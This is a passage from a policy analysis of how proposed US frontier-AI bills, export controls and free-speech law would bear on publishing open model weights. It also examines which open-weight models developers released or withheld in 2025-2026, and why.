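The framework has been less voluntary in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

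Both companies were hosting the models, so Anthropic could take its models off its servers for 19 days and then put them back. If it had published the weights on June 11, the department could have had the official download page removed but could not have removed copies that others had made. A government that relies on withdrawing models after release therefore has good reason to be stricter about open weights before release.

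The August essay in Tech Policy Press argued that the federal review should apply to open-weight models, which suggests that the review did not clearly cover them. If it does, a publisher is in a worse position than Ng's imagined company facing a jury, because lawyers can study how courts have interpreted reasonable care but not the review's secret criteria.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

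Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) resembles California's SB 53 but adds outside verification and a power to block. It contains no exemption for open-weight models.

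Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a transparency report by release and report serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

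The bill lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and transparency report. A company that hosts a model for six months and then publishes its weights could not simply reuse tests of the filtered product. The bill does not require tests of altered versions, although the Commerce official who writes the detailed rules could add that requirement.

A company would not need the verifier's approval to publish weights, and could publish them between the verifier's reports, which are due at least every six months. The company would have to answer the verifier's recommendations, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them.

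The verifier's standard is also easier for an open release to meet than it looks. The verifier must decide whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those benefits include the ones the model would bring even if it were only hosted, which negligence law would leave out when comparing publishing with hosting. In the earlier invented example, publishing was negligent because it added only $2.2 billion in benefits over hosting, while a 5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe meant an expected loss of $5 billion. Suppose that the model also brings $10 billion in benefits however the company releases it. Its total benefits of $12.2 billion then exceed the expected loss, so the model passes under the bill.

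The bill's power to block a release lies mainly in emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Because only the risk has to be imminent, the Secretary could argue that publishing a dangerous model creates a present risk on the day of release, even if no attack follows for years. The finding does not depend on the model's benefits.

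An order could apply to "particular means or channels of access" and could depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore forbid a company from publishing a model's weights but let it keep selling access to the same model. This is the closest the bill comes to a rule aimed at open weights.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. An order also covers fine-tuned or compressed copies and copies merged with another model. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not bind a stranger who independently fine-tunes a downloaded copy. A publisher could comply with an order issued after release by no longer distributing the model. Such an order would achieve little, but it would not impose the impossible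 shutdown duty that critics saw in early drafts of SB 1047.

The July text is unclear about models that match others already in circulation. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", so a publisher could argue that an older open-weight model already gives anyone the same help. However, the bill separately excludes information available from a source "other than a foundation model", which implies that information available only from other models is not excluded. The Secretary would probably rely on that clause against the publisher's argument. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion.

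Under the incident rules, unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt, so licence terms matter more than they do under SB 53. A developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards might have to report, within 72 hours, every copy it learns of that has had them removed. This would give developers a small reason to drop their restrictions on use.

The July text creates no liability to victims when other people misuse a model. It leaves general laws such as negligence in force, so a developer that published a model without objection from the Secretary could still lose a lawsuit. It overrides state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

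### The December bills and the Senate draft

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it, and two stronger bills had appeared. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills. Stan described the separate Senate draft in September, before its text was published.

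| Proposal | How the government could stop a release | Who would test | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency order | Licensed private verifiers | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of a licence that every advanced model needs | Private verifiers | Stronger laws survive |
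| SAFE AI Act, draft | Power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stronger laws survive |
| Senate draft, September | Power to block models judged unsafe, open to challenge in court | Negotiators had not agreed | Overrides them |

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights, but some of the differences they describe would matter a good deal to a publisher.

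The most important difference is who has to act. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a release goes ahead unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it, and the Secretary must justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. Under the MONITOR Act, developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Krueger warns that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model with inconclusive results would reach the public under the FRONTIER Act but might not under the MONITOR Act. Regulators can accept uncertainty about a hosted model more easily because they can revisit the decision. A licensing law could therefore end much open release near the frontier without any finding that an open-weight model was dangerous.

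The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government. Its effect on open-weight release would depend on whether a model must still meet those standards after someone alters its weights. Evaluators would work inside the companies before a model is used internally or externally, so they would at least have time to try hostile fine-tuning. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI development. Those duties concern the company's own conduct, so a company that publishes its weights could meet them just as well as one that hosts its models.

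SAFE's liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, is more troublesome. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack intends the result, so the rule as Hashim and colleagues describe it probably doesn't cover that case. But a small company might fine-tune a downloaded model and run it as an agent that breaks into someone else's network. As with SB 1047, much then depends on how the law defines whose model it is. If it still counts as the original developer's, premise 1 is true again, and the developer has no way to supervise or correct the agent. If responsibility passes to the company that altered or ran the model, the original developer largely avoids liability.

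Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A publisher with federal approval could therefore still face a stricter duty in California.

The Senate draft's duty of care would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were running the talks on the draft. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the threshold for "most advanced" rises as the frontier advances, a developer whose open-weight models stay some months behind might never be covered.

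Other bills would impose the harsher duties in the earlier table. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. As with SB 1047's shutdown duty, the effect on publishers depends on whether the requirement extends to copies on other people's machines. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would explicitly prohibit deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer complies with an Energy Department testing programme. The penalty is at least $1 million a day. On that description, a publisher could comply by taking part in the programme, and the bill would become a ban only if the publisher also had to pass the tests.

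### The dispute after Kimi K3

The argument became heated in July, mostly for reasons unrelated to these bills. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese labs it accused of distilling American models.

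The open letter that Nvidia backed, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on July 24. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) counted more than 50 companies behind it, while a set of personal notes, *Anthropic's position on open weights models (2026)*, counts 235, probably because the list grew, and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Anthropic declined to sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days later.

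Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but rejected its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that wide access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks, with less capable models exempt.

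Masnick replied in Techdirt that this amounted to banning whatever made open models good. He has a point about models that can do serious harm. Users value open weights because they can change the model, run it in private and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Amodei thinks open models are riskier for much the same reasons. If a test counts those freedoms as risks, some models will fail it because of qualities their users want.

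Masnick's charge does not hold for models below that level, because a model that is harmless in anyone's hands would pass with all its freedoms intact. Amodei also did not say what should happen to a model that fails. He called for testing and said the results should show how large the risk from open models is and whether developers can reduce it. It is therefore unclear whether he wants a duty to test or an approval rule.

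Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed labs stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can meet more easily than start-ups or open-model developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the company's worries about hacking credible, but agreed that restricting access may favour large companies.

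In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it already was. Anthropic would be unlikely to have drafted such a bill if it were trying to outlaw its open competitors, though it might still have been protecting its own business, as Hashim believed.

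People in this dispute often treated a ban on Chinese models and a duty on frontier developers as one policy. The ban restricts American users according to where a model comes from. It involves none of the four premises, places no duty on American developers, and might increase demand for American open weights. The duty applies according to what a model can do, and American authorities can enforce it far more easily against American developers than Chinese ones. If Congress adopted only the duty, American companies would publish less and businesses could download Chinese models instead. If it adopted both, American businesses would have few strong open-weight models from any country, though people who ignore the law could still find the Chinese ones.

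Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm China too.

### When a capability test would start to bind

In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted models in cyber capabilities, which gives a rough idea of how soon a test would affect them. If examiners set a fixed limit on hacking ability and the first hosted model reached it in January, open-weight models would reach it between May and August on that estimate. The test would then begin to stop their developers' best releases.

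If examiners set a lower limit for open weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend, open developers would have less time. A limit set at the frontier's level three months earlier would leave them between one and four months.

Mythos was announced in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean open-weight models matching its hacking abilities between August and November 2026. Clark's prediction of a year and a half would put that in October 2027. The estimates may differ because the institute measured a general lag, whereas Mythos was a sudden jump that competitors could find harder to copy. But distillation helps competitors catch up, and Amodei thinks it can bring China's best models within a few months of America's, although not level with them.

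Legislation is slower. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its standards would apply from July 2028. Open-weight models would have gained the abilities that only hosted models had in January 2027 by some point between May and August 2027, 11 to 14 months before the standards applied. The bill's emergency orders would cover this gap because they would be available almost immediately.

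After that, the effect depends on whether the limit moves. If it were fixed, hosted models would keep improving while American open-weight models stopped near the limit, so the lag would grow from months to years. The R Street coalition predicted this gradual phasing out for SB 1047. If examiners looked only at the danger a release adds, open developers could keep following the frontier at a distance.

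Orders under the July FRONTIER Act would in practice work more like the moving limit. A provisional order followed by a final one lasts at most 135 days, and one renewal extends that to about seven and a half months, roughly the length of the lag. By the time the Secretary considered renewing an order against the first open-weight model of a given strength, a foreign developer might well have released an equally strong one. Because the renewal has to rest on the facts at that time, the American developer could argue that its own release would no longer make much difference.

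All of this assumes that open-weight models lag about as much in other areas as they do in hacking. An open-weight model could be further behind in biology, particularly if its developer had filtered the training data. A test would then affect programming models first.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The bills discussed so far either restrict open release or leave it alone. The Manhattan Institute's October paper proposes to encourage it by giving leading labs antitrust protection in return for publishing model weights on a schedule. Unlike a carve-out, this addresses the labs' commercial reasons for withholding even their older models.

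The offer has some value, because competitors who agree on how to handle dangerous models risk accusations of restraining trade. But Congress may grant part of it without asking for anything in return. In July, Schiff and Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier risks, which wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) lists as S. 5105. If such a law gave labs the protection they most wanted, they would have less reason to publish anything in exchange.

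A release schedule is also hard to combine with a safety test, because it fixes a date while the danger depends on what the model can do and what else is available by then. A one-year delay is longer than the estimated lag, so other developers would usually have published models as good at hacking already, and the release would add little danger. A three-month delay would often make the American model the first open-weight model of its strength. The trade would be fairly safe with a long delay and a test of altered versions just before publication. An outside examiner would need to run that test, since a lab that had already received its antitrust protection would be tempted to fail its own model and keep the weights.

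The trade also harms competition in one way, because it relaxes the antitrust limits that restrain the leading labs from acting together. In return, it produces more open weights, which help smaller companies compete with those labs. The exchange seems worthwhile only if the labs' protection from antitrust law is limited to safety matters and the published models are recent enough for a competitor to want them.

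### Export controls and free speech

Export controls are an unreliable way to stop open release, because American export rules generally do not cover freely available information. A company may need a licence to send controlled software to one foreign customer but not to publish it to the world. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rules for the weights of the largest models exempted open-weight ones, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rules. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department is willing to use its export powers on hosted models. The department could also try to act before a model's weights are published, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July, would often prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.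 Chip controls affect open release indirectly because, as Amodei notes, they hamper the training of models that American law cannot reach, which would slow the Chinese open-weight releases that an American test cannot stop.

The First Amendment may limit approval rules more than liability rules, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export licences for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than the code in either case, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas,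 and nobody reads billions of numbers that way. A court that treated weights as speech would look closely at the approval procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to justify their decisions and required prompt review by a judge. The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but it bars ordinary court review of a provisional order until a final order replaces it, which could take 45 days. A developer could still go to court immediately to argue that the power itself is unconstitutional.

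## What developers released once rules applied

According to Premise 4, developers who face penalties for other people's misuse will stop publishing their weights. Since August 2025, developers in the United States, Europe and China have decided what to publish with frontier rules in force, although the strictest duties in SB 1047 have never applied to anyone.

### Releases and refusals since August 2025

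OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to State of AI. Most of the strongest releases after that were Chinese. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. By September, Hedlin also listed the Chinese models GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models.

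Western companies released larger models that autumn. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The same month, Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

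| Date | Decision | Developer's home | Frontier rules that could apply | Above a compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | US | EU AI Act, not yet enforceable | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 | China | EU AI Act, not yet enforceable; Chinese rules on generative AI | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer (30 billion weights) | US | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Probably not |
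| By September 2026 | Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish GLM-5.3, V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 | China | EU AI Act; Chinese rules on generative AI | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | US | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Possibly the EU's, probably not California's |
| October 2026 | Meta keeps its stronger Muse Wonder closed | US | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Mistral publishes Large 4 | France | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Unclear |
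| December 2026 | Amazon publishes Ergo | US | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Unclear |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI still keep Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra closed | US | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Probably both |

A release is evidence of a law's effect only if the law covered the model, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it did. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not give the model's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it roughly using the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. By that rule, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

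Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its weights for any one token, so training it takes much less compute than its size suggests. It would have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion tokens and California's 10^26 after about 400 trillion, 25 times as many as Llama was trained on. This estimate leaves out later stages of training, which now use a lot of compute, but it is quite possible that one of the largest American open-weight models was never a frontier model under SB 53.

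### Why companies said they published

Amazon (2026) gave a commercial reason. It wrote that customers had said open weights put them in control of their AI because they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, adds that Amazon wanted to offer an American model to businesses that do not want to expose their prompts and data to an outside company.

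Amazon also rents out the computers that many people will run Ergo on, and it tuned the model for its own chips. The licence lets anyone run, alter and redistribute Ergo for free, subject to a use policy. But a company with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to the model, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon can therefore give the weights away and still prevent large cloud competitors from selling access to the model without its consent.

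Meta said its release was part of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone and advancing safety research across the field. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, expects open models to dominate and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. He welcomes Chinese developers who want to use Muse Spark Open.

Kitson suggests, as an explanation for the release, that Muse Spark Open fits the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. It probably does not qualify, because Meta's licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though apparently not all, can use the model for free. The smaller Muse Glimmer is more likely to qualify because Meta published it under the Apache 2.0 licence. In any case, the exemption relieves a developer of very little.

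The July letter on open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), recalls that software companies once thought they had to keep their code secret, and that open-source software now supports most of the internet. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and IBM among the first to sign. All four sell chips, computers or computing services that become more valuable when more people have models to run. OpenAI also signed but still keeps its best models closed, so signing the letter doesn't reliably predict what a company will release.

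Chinese labs have a different mix of motives, and government support matters more to them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that Beijing supports open weights partly to make up for a shortage of computing power and partly to give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. They add that this support takes advantage of the lack of American legal tools for regulating published weights. These are two analysts' explanations of state policy, and a lab may have simpler reasons, such as winning customers who would not otherwise have heard of it.

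### Why companies held models back

Meta kept Muse Wonder, its most advanced model, closed. In a Bloomberg interview that Kitson relays, Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. "Security" could refer to misuse, theft or copying by competitors. Wang did not mention a frontier law. That omission is informative because Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and complained publicly about legal uncertainty, would have had good reason to blame the law if it could.

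The Manhattan Institute noted that companies that sell access to models also worry about distillation. A competitor can distil a hosted model too, but the host can limit how many answers each account gets and close suspicious accounts. A competitor that has the weights can generate as many answers as its computers allow.

Safety concerns delayed one release and influenced others. Z.AI kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers until vetted partners had tested it. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in the company's own risk framework. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had tested altered versions of the model.

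Governments also pressured developers without passing a law, as the US government did over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, or even barring their public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

Meta's decision to keep its multimodal models out of Europe, which Lofgren cited in 2024, is still the clearest case of a developer withholding weights because of the law. Meta published those models elsewhere, so the law changed where it offered the weights but did not stop it from publishing them.

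### What the releases show about premise 4

The record contradicts the broadest form of the critics' prediction, that any frontier rule will end open release. Companies with large legal departments published large models while California's disclosure law and the EU AI Act were in force. Meta became more open as enforcement began, which is especially hard to reconcile with that prediction. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026. Eight days later, *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) reported the company's plan. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release in October as a change of direction.

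Some or all of the American models may have been below SB 53's threshold, which makes this weaker evidence about that law. But Meta did much of what SB 53 requires anyway. It published a framework with conditions for release, tested the model against them, and put detailed results in a model card. These steps evidently did not deter the company from releasing the weights.

Mistral Large 4 is potentially the best evidence about a stricter rule. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which it may release a model with systemic risk only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it published Large 4 after the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act. If the model was above 10^25 FLOP, a developer that depends on selling AI models decided it could operate under a duty to mitigate risk. But the enforcement unit was small and had not yet punished anyone, so Mistral may have judged that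 a fine was unlikely rather than that it could satisfy a strict regulator.

None of these releases tests the duties in SB 1047. No developer has had to decide whether to publish a model while a state attorney general could sue over derivatives or stop a release that posed an unreasonable risk. The releases, including Amazon's release of Ergo on December 1, 2026, also predate the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

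Ordinary negligence law did apply to the American releases. Meta and Amazon released their models despite the kind of legal uncertainty that Lee thought would stop a cautious company. Uncertain liability therefore does not always deter rich companies.

Their lawyers had an easier decision than the one Lee imagined, however, because similar models were already public. On Amazon's software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of the Chinese open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6 and Muse Spark Open at 28.1, but well behind Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, Kimi led Ergo by 63.3 to 46.2. These tests measure usefulness, not danger, and the first is Amazon's own. Still, a company can argue that releasing a model added little risk if anyone could already download one roughly as strong.

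Of the American releases in the table, gpt-oss came closest to advancing what open-weight models could do in a dangerous field, biology, and OpenAI judged the added risk to be small. No American company has yet published the kind of model for which a duty of care would matter most, one that is clearly the first to make serious harm much easier.

The record also does not include models that a company decided not to train, or finished and then shelved on legal advice. Outsiders see only the releases and a few announced refusals, so a law could deter several projects without any of them appearing in this table.

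### Telling legal causes from commercial ones

American companies now tend to publish models somewhat below the frontier and keep their strongest ones closed. The R Street coalition predicted that SB 1047 would cause something close to this, but it happened without SB 1047. If Congress passed a similar duty next year and the pattern continued, critics could easily blame the law for something companies were already doing.

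A more capable model is both more dangerous to publish and more profitable to keep closed, so knowing which models stay closed does not show whether danger or profit is the cause. Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different release decisions.

| What to look at | If the law is the main cause | If business is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Models near a legal threshold | Many open releases just below it and few just above | No sudden change at the threshold |
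| Timing | Releases stop when a duty takes effect | Releases stop when a company takes the lead or finds enough paying customers |
| Companies under the same law | Companies with equally dangerous models behave alike | Sellers of chips and computing publish, while sellers of model access do not |
| A version without the dangerous knowledge | The developer publishes it | The developer keeps it, because it would still compete with the paid product |
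| Geography | The developer excludes places with the strict law | The developer withholds the weights everywhere |

The evidence so far mainly concerns the third row, and it favours the commercial explanation. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all face the same American law. Amazon earns money when people run models on its computers, and Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. Both released large open-weight models in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend much more on selling access to their models, kept their best models closed. The comparison is imperfect because the closed models are also stronger, and so may be more dangerous.

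Mistral and the Chinese labs complicate this, since they also sell access to models. They probably publish models anyway because companies behind the leaders have less to lose from copying and more need of attention. State of AI reports that in October 2025 Reflection AI, a start-up that called itself America's open frontier lab, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. Its investors evidently thought that openness could attract customers. If that explanation is right, some of these companies may become more closed as they catch up, whatever the law requires.

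The fourth row would probably give the clearest answer. A developer that fears liability for biological weapons should be willing to publish a version without the relevant biology, provided filtering or removable modules work at that size. If the developer withholds even that version, fear of this liability is probably not the reason.

Once the EU's product liability rules start to apply on December 9, it will be possible to compare open-weight releases before and after that date. If companies stopped releasing weights in Europe but continued elsewhere, liability would be the likely explanation. A worldwide pause would be harder to interpret, especially if a strong new competitor had appeared in the same month.

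Internal documents would help too. A lawsuit might eventually reveal a memo in which lawyers advised against a release or executives worried about lost sales. Public statements are less reliable, because companies that oppose regulation have a reason to blame the law, those that want to look responsible have a reason to cite safety, and few like to say that they are protecting their revenue.

### Whether open release would end or move

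Strict American obligations would bind American developers most directly. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries. On this view, a de facto ban in the United States would move open release abroad rather than end it.

The strongest open-weight models were already mostly Chinese by September 2026, before any American law imposed such a duty. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), described widespread global use of Chinese open-weight models in December 2025 and urged policymakers to find out how people deploy them. The law could therefore speed up the shift to Chinese models, but it would not be the only cause.

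Government action against hosted models can also push customers toward open-weight ones. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, foreign developers advertised themselves as safer suppliers. Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, told customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. An approval rule that let officials withdraw hosted models at short notice could therefore increase demand for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

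Rules can still reach a model published abroad. The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models commercially in Europe, although fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets there. American authorities could act against the sites that distribute the model, the cloud companies that host it and the businesses that build on it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Such measures affect a criminal with a private copy much less than a company that wants to stay within the law.

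If release moved abroad, the danger would remain about the same, because published weights reach every country. The safety gained from an American obligation would then depend on who would have published first. A ban on a model that trails Kimi K3.1 Pro would prevent little harm. A ban on publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra would prevent more, at least until a foreign developer released something similar. Neither ban would address authoritarian governments' use of AI, which Anthropic considers a danger whether or not the weights are open, since the worst model might be one that a lab trained in secret for the Chinese military.

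Open release can move to another country only if that country allows it, and China may become less permissive. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July 7 Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, and links the idea to concern about hacking. Ten days after that report, Xi Jinping called for more open source. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that he also asked for security and controllability in the same speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance these goals.

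By August, Cheung and Wang thought China was moving toward a policy that would let labs publish basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* read them as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued instead that Beijing was showing it could shut off the supply without yet doing so. Chinese open-weight models were still among the strongest when Amazon published its comparison in December.

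These plans weaken the argument that American rules would only shift open release to China. If Beijing reviewed frontier models before publication and Congress adopted a similar test, developers in both countries might stop publishing models that reached roughly the level of danger that worried their governments. Europe would be the obvious remaining place for open release. Mistral could continue there, though it would still be subject to the EU AI Act. Developers elsewhere would need enough chips and money to train a frontier model, and few of them have both.
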